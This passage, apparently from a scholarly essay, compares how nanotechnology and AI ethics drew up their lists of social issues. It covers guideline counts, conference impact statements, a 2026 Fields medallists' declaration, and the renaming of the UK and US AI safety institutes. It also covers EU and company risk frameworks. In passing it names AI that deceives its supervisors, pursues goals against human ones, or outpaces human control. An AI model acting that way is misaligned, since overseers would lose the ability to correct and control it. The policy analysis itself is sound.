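The Act's list had little influence on research, which paid more attention to toxicity than to two of the listed issues, intelligence enhancement and self-replicating machines. The National Toxicology Program, a federal testing programme, began studying titanium dioxide, carbon nanotubes and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals) in October 2003, two months before President Bush signed the Act. The list did have some effect, since NSF's 2004 call for a national centre included both the enhancement of human intelligence and AI. But the call also included workforce needs and barriers to selling nanotechnology, so applicants could easily choose another topic.

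The outcome also counts against Schummer's prediction, at least for government spending. Visionaries got their ideas into a law, but toxicologists, whom he did not count among the leaders of the debate, got the larger budget. To explain why one visionary topic, machines that copy themselves uncontrollably, disappeared, Bennett and Sarewitz suggest that scientists had a motive to insist such machines were impossible. If they were possible, there would be a strong case for stopping some research, which scientists found unthinkable. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that this is speculation, and the chemists' technical objections might have been enough to end the topic on their own.

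A better case for steering comes from White House officials. In 2004 the budget and science offices told agencies to support research on nanotechnology's "various societal implications". According to the memos as quoted in the 2006 review, agencies were to do this by giving high priority to "human health and environmental issues". The officials kept the broad phrase but gave it a narrow meaning. In fiscal year 2005 the EPA moved its nanotechnology resources to toxicity studies, and EHS spending later doubled.

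This sequence is what one would expect if the definition mattered, but there are at least three other explanations for it.

Toxicity was easier to study than whether society was heading in the wrong direction. A funder could pay for an experiment on rats and expect a result in a few years, but it was not clear what experiment would settle the broader question. This may be why British and European officials also called for toxicity research, although they had not copied Congress's list.

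Regulators also had legal duties. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had to assess whether nanomaterials on the market might endanger people or the environment. It also had to decide whether a nanomaterial with the same composition as an existing chemical counted as a new one. The European Union was preparing a law, REACH, that would make companies register any chemical they made or imported if the amount was more than a tonne a year. Neither law required anyone to report on who would benefit from nanotechnology.

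The third explanation is that companies and insurers wanted the data. Swiss Re needed to know roughly how likely a nanomaterial was to cause illness before it could price insurance against that risk. A coalition of companies, campaigners and the industry's trade association asked Congress for more EHS research. The campaign group Environmental Defense had called for at least $100 million a year, and the 2009 plan included most of that amount. No group with comparable influence seems to have lobbied for research on power or fairness.

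Together these explanations could account for most of the growth in toxicology even if nobody had tried to define a social or ethical issue. But they are partly connected to definitions, because legislators had decided long before nanotechnology that government should deal with a chemical's toxicity but not with the fair distribution of its benefits. Regulators therefore had staff and procedures for questions about toxicity but not for questions about distribution. If early choices steered the research, some of the most important were probably made in these older laws rather than in the debate about nanoethics.

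The available evidence cannot show how large each effect was. Spending totals do not show why an official approved a project, and the scarcity of articles on a topic could mean that funders rejected proposals or that nobody wrote any. NSF's files on rejected proposals would help to distinguish between these two explanations. It would also help to compare countries that had similar chemical laws but divided their research budgets differently.

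The case of the workers in the nanotube factory helps a little in choosing between the explanations. The President's advisers gave research on workplace hazards the highest priority, and the 2006 review agreed that it was critically important. The critical issues the review lists are how toxicity varies with the type of material, the route of exposure, the dose and the biological effect. It doesn't list whether workers had seen their exposure records or had any say in the safety limit. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the omission, because a survey could have covered both questions and would probably have cost much less than a long animal study. Insurers and regulators may not have needed the answers, but it is also quite likely that the people who planned safety research did not think of such questions as part of safety.

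## How AI ethics drew up its list of issues

Governments paid for much of the early work on nanotechnology, which let them tell researchers which social questions to study. Nobody was in that position in AI, where companies, ministries, professional bodies and campaigners each published their own lists of principles, mostly after 2016. Scholars then tried to work out what the lists had in common.

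### What carries over from nanotechnology

In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation that people in AI were not applying the lessons of nanotechnology. Maynard had co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health effects. They wrote that nanotechnology did well because its planners listened early to activists, educators and other people who were not experts in the science. By contrast, the White House was giving priority to the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings on AI favoured technical experts.

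This account of nanotechnology is slightly too favorable. Maynard and Dudley cite the 2003 Act as a commitment to broad participation, but its clause on citizens' panels was included in exchange for one Congress member's support.

For *Good governance as a response to discontents?* (2021), Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues read 49 policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2018. They found that many of the worries were familiar from earlier technologies, but that policymakers had made little use of what people had learned from those. One European Parliament document even said that the internet and mobile phones could not be a starting point for thinking about AI, because the future would be too different from the past. Ulnicane and colleagues wanted policymakers to include groups beyond government and business, and to keep business interests from capturing the discussion.

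They also noticed that policymakers much preferred codes of ethics to regulation. Several documents warned that regulation could stifle innovation, or that nobody could define AI well enough to regulate it. Hardly any raised the same doubts about codes of ethics. But if AI is too vague to regulate, it is presumably too vague for a code as well, unless nobody expects the code to be binding.

The vagueness also caused problems in nanotechnology. The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished his side had spent less time worrying about the "ology" and more time working out which things were dangerous. He thought they had probably lost ten years.

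The two technologies differ most in who leads them. Roco (2023) puts the US government's investment in nanotechnology research since 2000 at about $40 billion. A public funder can attach conditions to its money, as the National Science Foundation did with some nanotechnology centres. A European advisory committee wrote in 2017 that five large technology companies controlled "the vast majority" of AI development. Companies that pay for their own research do not have to accept such conditions.

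AI also spread much faster than nanotechnology. Scholars were arguing about nanotechnology's issues while its products were still modest. By 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and there was still no agreed list of its social and ethical issues.

### Counting the principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made one of the best-known attempts to find out what the lists shared. They searched web pages that collected links to AI principles, went through Google results for phrases such as "ethical AI", and followed up references until April 2019. They found 84 documents, 88 percent of which had appeared after 2016.

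One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the tags into eleven categories.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Some of the terms it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Bias, inclusion, redress, access |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, prevention of harm |
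| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | Well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, though five appeared in more than half. These counts overstate the agreement, because organisations interpreted the same principle differently. Some took transparency to mean publishing source code, while others took it to mean disclosing who had invested in AI. Some of the proposed measures would also conflict. For example, collecting more data about more kinds of people may reduce bias but makes it harder to give those people control over their data.

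The totals depend on how the researchers grouped the terms. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines, many of which were also among the 84, and found solidarity in 10 of the 21 (48 percent). The results differ partly because Hagendorff counted "solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion" as one issue, whereas Jobin and colleagues put inclusion under justice. A reader of Jobin and colleagues' review would think that the guidelines neglected solidarity, while a reader of Hagendorff's would think that about half of them discussed it.

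Ulnicane and colleagues make the criticism that AI ethics has borrowed its principles from biomedical ethics, and they cite the 84-document review as evidence. But the reviewers took their categories partly from the literature on ethics, so they counted a company that asked only for "security" as supporting "non-maleficence", a term from medical ethics for avoiding harm. Some of the resemblance to biomedical ethics may therefore come from how the reviewers grouped the terms.

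The more important part of the criticism holds whatever the count. Medical ethicists can usually assume that the research is worth doing, since it aims at cures, and can concentrate on protecting patients. It is much less obvious that any given AI system is worth building. Principles for building a system well do not settle whether to build it, just as a fair exposure limit for nanotube workers does not settle whether anyone needs the nanotubes.

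The lists also reflected who wrote them. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, government agencies issued 18, and a federation of trade unions issued one. The United States and Britain accounted for 40 percent, and no African or South American country had a document of its own. Companies tended to propose technical solutions, while data protection offices preferred audits. Companies also mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. Public bodies emphasized jobs more. Solidarity, which came last in the count, was mostly about jobs and the social safety net, and it might have appeared more often if more unions had written guidelines.

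### What the guidelines left out

Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines that Hagendorff compared. The counts hardly changed when he later compared 22 guidelines. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) gives figures of 82 percent each for privacy and fairness and 77 percent for accountability.

Only one of the 21 guidelines, a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, dealt with what Hagendorff calls the hidden costs of AI. These include energy use and the work of people who label data or screen disturbing material for low pay. Much like the workers in the nanotube factory, these people face a hazard so that others can have a product, and they have little influence over their conditions. The early planners of nanotechnology research did study the dust that factory workers were exposed to, whereas the other 20 AI guidelines did not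 address the work of labelling and screening.

Hagendorff also found that almost no guideline discussed political propaganda, and that none discussed how corporate funding affects university research. Only the Montréal Declaration, which came out of a Canadian university, dealt with democratic control of AI.

He offers two explanations for the pattern. One is that the most common issues are those that engineers have, or expect to have, technical fixes for. Several large companies already offered software for detecting bias, but software could not raise labellers' wages. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good, and it resembles the preference for measurable harms in nanotechnology.

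Hagendorff's other explanation is that men wrote most of the guidelines. Among the named authors, 37.1 percent were women, or 31.3 percent without the reports from AI Now, an organisation led mainly by women. He draws on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who thought that men tend to approach moral problems through rules and women through relationships. AI Now's reports covered the wider social setting more than the other guidelines did. But the organisation's job was to study the social effects of AI, so its reports might have been much the same with more male authors.

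Hagendorff was struck most by another omission, writing that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats or malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task. He added that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. He was mistaken about the guidelines, because his sample included the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and the OpenAI Charter, which is entirely about AGI. He may have missed the subject because his table had no row for it.

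Other scholars left AGI out on purpose. Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, traced research on social effects from the genome project through nanotechnology to AI, and proposed separating AGI from the "weak AI" already in use. They thought that hype about AGI might hide more pressing questions, and that AGI was unforeseeable because nobody had a theory of common-sense reasoning. Promoters of nanotechnology had similarly used a definition to exclude grey goo. The separation made some sense in 2019 as advice about where to start, but it soon became outdated. By 2026, general-purpose AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, even though there was still no accepted theory of common sense.

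Animals and AI systems themselves received very little attention. In *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Andrea Owe and Seth Baum (2021) examined academic research, statements of principles and practical projects, and found that attention to nonhumans was limited and inconsistent. Most of it came from one line of academic research, on the moral status of AI. A few statements of principles did address nonhumans. The Montréal Declaration called for AI to benefit "all sentient creatures", whereas a UNESCO report specified that dignity belongs to humans and not to robots.

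### When a count becomes a definition

By 2025 there were enough reviews of guidelines to compare with one another. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several, covering 22, 70, 47 and 200 documents. The review of 70 found that transparency, privacy and accountability dominated, much as in 2019. The review of 47 concentrated on four principles chosen beforehand, so it was not designed to identify others. The review of 200 found 17 principles.

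*Ethics Testing* (2026), which proposes testing generative AI systematically for ethical harms, uses those 17 principles to define "ethics" so that testers know what to look for. Testers do need a list, and using this one is an improvement on testing only for fairness. But the 17 principles began as a record of what organisations had chosen to write about. If a company tests its model against all of them and finds nothing wrong, it has shown only that the model avoids the harms that earlier organisations thought of and were willing to mention.

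Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the first version of the AI Risk Repository in 2024. They searched for existing classifications of AI risks and extracted every risk, along with its wording and source. The first version listed 777 risks from 43 documents, and later editions have more than doubled the number of risks.

The team sorted each risk in two ways. One concerns its cause: whether a person or an AI system brings it about, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system is in use. The other uses seven subject areas:

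- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- human-computer interaction, such as overreliance
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- failures and limitations of AI systems, including AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones

The repository therefore covers both AI ethics and AI safety.

In the first version, 63 percent of the documents covered unfair discrimination, 61 percent covered loss of privacy, and 54 percent covered cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm. Only 12 percent covered the pressure on companies and countries to race one another, and only 2 percent (one document) covered the welfare and rights of AI systems. The average document covered about a third of the 23 subcategories, and none covered all of them.

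Anyone who relied on a single list would therefore have missed most of the subject, which is a good reason to combine lists. But the percentages measure how much attention a risk receives, not how important it is. The documents also cite one another, so a risk that appears in 27 of them may come from far fewer independent judgements. Like Lewenstein's survey of nanotechnology, the repository is compiled from what other people have already written.

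### Asking researchers to name the issues

Giving people a finished list may not change much. Hagendorff describes an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven ethical scenarios. Those who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who had not.

Lewenstein wanted issues to emerge from the work itself. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried something close to this on a large scale. It required every paper to describe the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society.

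Few researchers had been doing so voluntarily. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from earlier years of NeurIPS and a similar conference. Only 15 percent of the papers connected the work to a societal need, and 1 percent discussed its potential for harm.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of the new statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The statements covered privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, among other things, but varied a great deal in how specific they were and whether they mentioned harms as well as benefits. The rules also allowed researchers to say that the question did not apply to them, which was tempting for anyone whose paper was mostly theory.

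The format made cumulative effects easy to overlook. Suppose 500 papers each make face recognition slightly more accurate. Each author can truthfully say that their paper will have little effect on society, and nobody has to write about the combined effect of all 500.

In 2021 the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, which included an item on whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist is quicker to complete and easier to enforce, but it resembles the tick-box list that Viseu had feared at Cornell.

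Stanford University took a different approach with its Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in a 2021 article. Researchers who apply for certain grants have to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will address them. A panel of academics from different fields responds and may ask for changes. The researchers receive no money until they have finished the process.

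The review first covered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. In a survey of participating researchers, all were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. The respondents had also just received money through the programme, and their answers cannot show whether the changes prevented any harm.

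The main advantage over NeurIPS is probably the timing, because researchers can still change a project when they are writing the grant proposal, but can only describe its effects once the paper is finished. But the panel's most common concerns were close to those already in the guidelines. Asking researchers and professors to name the issues may not produce a new list if they have all read the guidelines.

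Stanford had to create a new body because its institutional review board was not supposed to consider such questions. American universities have these boards to protect people who take part in research. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs them, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they weigh. If a team wants to build a system that recognises faces, for example, the board can ask whether the people in the photographs consented, but it should not ask what the police might do with the system.

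The rule sensibly keeps a board from blocking a study of immigration or gun control because its members fear the effect on policy. But it also excludes most of what Lewenstein wanted people to discuss from the one ethics review that many American researchers have to pass. Jobin and colleagues add that the boards, unless given a much broader remit, are unlikely to oversee what governments and companies do with AI.

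### The mathematicians' declaration

In September 2026, mathematicians whose own work AI was changing raised an issue. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against using famous problems as benchmarks for AI. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

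One of the 25, Terence Tao, reproduced the text on his blog. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) makes roughly the following argument. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians would study the solution for years, simplify it and eventually put it in a textbook. AI companies want the solution as proof of what their models can do, so they announce it quickly, without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. Mathematicians then have the answer without the understanding that used to come with it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Bryna Kra as saying that machines produce solutions "faster than the mathematical community can read them".

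Much of this passes Lewenstein's power test. The companies gain publicity, mathematicians may lose credit for ideas that the models reuse, and the medallists say the outcome depends largely on "the humans in control of this new technology". But the central complaint is about understanding, and it would still apply if nobody had power over anyone else.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example that shows why. At about the age of 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125). The differences between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that the *n*th powers always end in a constant this way, equal to *n*! (here, 3 × 2 × 1). He did not prove the theorem, but the attempt later helped him understand polynomials. A child who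 asks a machine for the proof may miss this, even if they own the machine and chose freely to use it.

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but thought it implied that there was one right attitude to mathematics. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that. He did not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free access to its models but had never paid him.

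In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a sharper criticism. He compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, a once difficult task that satellite navigation has made trivial, and says nobody regrets the change. The comparison holds only if the answer is the main thing the medallists want, as it was for sailors, and the medallists say it is not.

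M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agreed that understanding matters most but also blamed the profession. Universities judge young mathematicians by their publications, and he found it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He thought the Fields medallists had wasted a chance to push the profession to change how it rewards people. This is a question about power within mathematics, which researchers in temporary posts can perhaps see more easily than medallists can.

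In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) recalls that people looking for one book on a library shelf often found a better one beside it. Online search mostly ended this, he notes, and as far as he knows, libraries' attempts to imitate it did not catch on. Losing a useful side effect of an old method is a real drawback. Whether it is an ethical issue may depend on whether anything replaces what was lost, and it is not yet clear what would do so for mathematics students.

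### Does a community produce a fuller list?

Mathematicians produced three quite different statements about AI within four months. The first was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. According to The Next Web (2026), a working group of 17 spent eight months on the declaration, which raised concerns about the use of AI models for warfare and mass surveillance. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that industry publicity gives a distorted image of the purposes of mathematics.

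The medallists wrote theirs, which does not mention warfare or surveillance, in about a week, and Tao regretted that there was no time to consult more widely. Five days later, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to the society's president about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Green (2026) explains in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see, independently of the companies, how fast AI is improving. Tao supported this letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

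So the issues that "emerged" depended on who was drafting, how long they took and whom they allowed to sign. Only some medallists signed the September declaration. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in July 2026, did not sign it and was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety.

Still, the mathematicians raised issues that the official lists had almost entirely missed. The closest issue in the 2019 review of 84 guidelines is the loss of skills, which the reviewers found in only one document. People outside mathematics were unlikely to know what a student learns from failing to solve a problem, or how long it takes to turn a proof into a textbook chapter. The declaration did not slow the companies. The following month OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports general agreement that the results ranged from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that were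 wrong.

A list that draws on affected communities is therefore likely to be fuller than one written by companies and ministries, but it will favour communities that can attract public attention. Mathematicians had an international union, widely read blogs and a prize that newspapers recognise, and *Le Monde* carried their complaint the day they published it. The people who label training data had a complaint at least as serious in 2018, and it appeared in one of 21 guidelines. Someone compiling a list could correct for this by seeking out groups that have not publicised their complaints, starting with the workers AI companies depend on.

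## How governments and companies define AI risk

Most AI ethics guidelines are not binding. But governments and AI companies also write definitions of risk for their own staff, and these affect which tests a new model goes through. Several organisations rewrote their definitions in 2025. Because the dates of these changes are known, researchers can compare what people worked on before and after, which is much harder to do for nanotechnology.

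### Britain's institute and bias

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced models. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its mandate, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave four priorities for testing:

- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons;
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy;
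- safeguards, and how easily people can break them;
- loss of control, for example because a model can deceive the people supervising it.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement Kyle said its work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and that his department dealt with bias "in other places".

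The 2023 mandate contradicts the word "always", at least on paper. The institute had also published a case study on bias, listed in a Canadian collection of resources as We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*. But that is only one case study, so Kyle may have been right that bias had never been central.

Kyle justified the change by arguing that better security would increase public confidence in AI and so help the economy. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, he added that the new name matched "public expectations" of such an organisation (Kyle, 2025), but he did not explain how he knew what the public expected.

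Critics raised different objections to the change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped from the agency's focus. He also warned that scandals over biased systems could turn the public against AI. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf worried about the harms still in focus. She welcomed scrutiny of military AI but feared that superficial tests, run in partnership with the companies, would lead to the approval of systems that were not ready.

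Later records can help settle Birtwistle's doubt. Kyle's main example of work in "other places" was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that ended in March 2025, a few weeks after he cited it. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts its total funding at just over £465,000, divided among four projects. By comparison, DSIT planned to spend £66 million on the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The comparison is a little unfair, since regulators also spend money on tackling discrimination, and Kyle had also mentioned the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are trustworthy.

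The department had also employed specialists in data ethics. Murray (2025) told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the specialists' unit had about 33 full-time staff in spring 2024 and that the department had since disbanded it. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), its public-sector work moved to the Government Digital Service, and other teams moved elsewhere in the department. But when asked how many people in the Government Digital Service now did equivalent work, Murray replied that there was "no direct equivalence". The specialists may all have kept their jobs, but outsiders could no longer easily find out how many still worked on ethics.

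Some of this work continued. Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) introduced a new ethics framework for public bodies, and the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) describes outside experts advising on fairness in projects such as AI tutoring. But both deal with how the government uses AI, whereas the institute tests models that companies sell to everyone. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that in May 2026 DSIT also redirected some of its ethics guidance work towards replacing old computer systems. Later that year the government abolished DSIT and split its responsibilities among other departments, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

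### What the institute did under its new name

Despite its name, the AI Security Institute covers risks beyond weapons and hacking. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. None is about bias, but societal resilience, which was new in 2025, includes job losses and people relying on AI too much.

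The institute extensively studied AI's influence on people. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* presented findings from almost 100,000 participants, including evidence that some people increasingly sought AI companionship while enjoying it less. This is the kind of soft impact that Swierstra and te Molder accused institutions of neglecting. The institute also funded outside research on emotional dependence. A preference for measurable physical harm therefore cannot explain why bias was missing, and Kyle's explicit exclusion of it is a more likely explanation.

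Kyle's announcement in February 2025 did not name loss of control, although he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves". By November 2026, loss of control was the institute's most prominent concern. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter in which the institute warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

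Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded on 30 November by calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims for the agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is "a force for good". Fairness is not listed, though the last aim is vague enough to include it. The latest Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

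The institute still depends on companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute lost access for 17 days and could not have tested those models during that time, however broadly it defined risk.

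### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

The American AI Safety Institute had a similar start. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes it as an office for understanding the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for harmful foreign influence in the AI systems of US adversaries.

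Lutnick's reason was mainly political. CIO Dive quotes him as saying that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". His new list still consisted mostly of national security risks, so he was objecting only to how officials had used the idea.

Taken literally, "demonstrable" is a strict standard. The month before, Anthropic had tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. An official applying that standard might have called this premature, even though biosecurity was one of Lutnick's own examples of demonstrable risk.

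Before the institute was renamed, *Wired* reported in March 2025 that it had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its agreement with outside researchers, and had instead asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In September 2025 the renamed centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included a test of how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. The centre therefore still tested for a kind of bias, but its definition included some biases and excluded others depending on who might be behind them.

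Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw the renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and international competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the institute's core mission had survived thanks to support from both parties. There is evidence for both views. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's main point of contact in government, which is a more cooperative role than a watchdog's. But by September 2026 US agencies were reviewing new models before release, and the White House considered those reviews important enough to delay Britain's.

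### The European list

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose *systemic risk*, meaning very large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a code of practice explaining how companies could comply. The experts published three drafts and a final version, so readers can see which risks they treated differently from one version to the next.

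The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the main list had four. Automated AI research was no longer a separate item, and discrimination had moved to a secondary list of risks for companies to consider.

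The final code, of July 2025, requires companies to assess and manage four risks for every model it covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For anything else, a company has to consider possible harms to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and decide whether its model poses any of them as a systemic risk. If so, it has to assess that risk too.

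Digital rights groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, objected to the demotion of fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected threats to reliable information. These critics had a good textual argument, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The other side could cite the same definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most capable models. Discrimination is not specific to them, because a simple program for screening job applicants can also discriminate.

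The two-part structure matters more than the wording of either list. A company can't decide that cyberattacks don't apply to it, but it can follow the process and conclude in good faith that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. Regulators would then have to challenge its judgement, which is harder than noticing a missing test. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

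### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies also keep their own lists of AI risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks. The first version, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the list to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

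OpenAI now tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with older technology), and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

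These criteria combine several of the tests that scholars had proposed for nanotechnology. A harm must be novel, plausible and measurable to qualify. Propaganda is old, its effects build up gradually, and nobody can count the deaths it causes. The AI expert Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that downgrading the risk was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI could answer that monitoring how people use the product can show who is running a disinformation campaign, while testing before release cannot show who will run one.

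The new framework affected testing immediately. OpenAI had rated earlier models such as o1 and GPT-4.5 as a "medium" risk for persuasion, but its safety report on o3 and o4-mini, published a day after the framework, included no persuasion rating for either model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Two months later, Google reported that it had tested Gemini 3 Pro for this risk and that the model had not reached the critical level.

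Two companies with similar products and much the same evidence made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months, so the evidence did not determine the choice. Their own lists of risks may matter less than this suggests, because both companies signed the European code. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April, but by August it had agreed under the code to assess harmful manipulation.

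### Researchers on either side of the line

The division between bias and security in these documents roughly matches a division between researchers in AI ethics and researchers in AI safety. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations were within one group. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the links between the two groups, so the groups could lose much of their contact if a few researchers changed jobs.

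The first figure should be compared with what would happen by chance. If the two groups were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within a group. If one group made up 80 percent of the researchers, 68 percent would (0.8² + 0.2²). So the groups are separate, but how separate depends on their relative sizes. Researchers can also use one another's results without writing a paper together, and most lawyers and philosophers don't publish at machine learning conferences.

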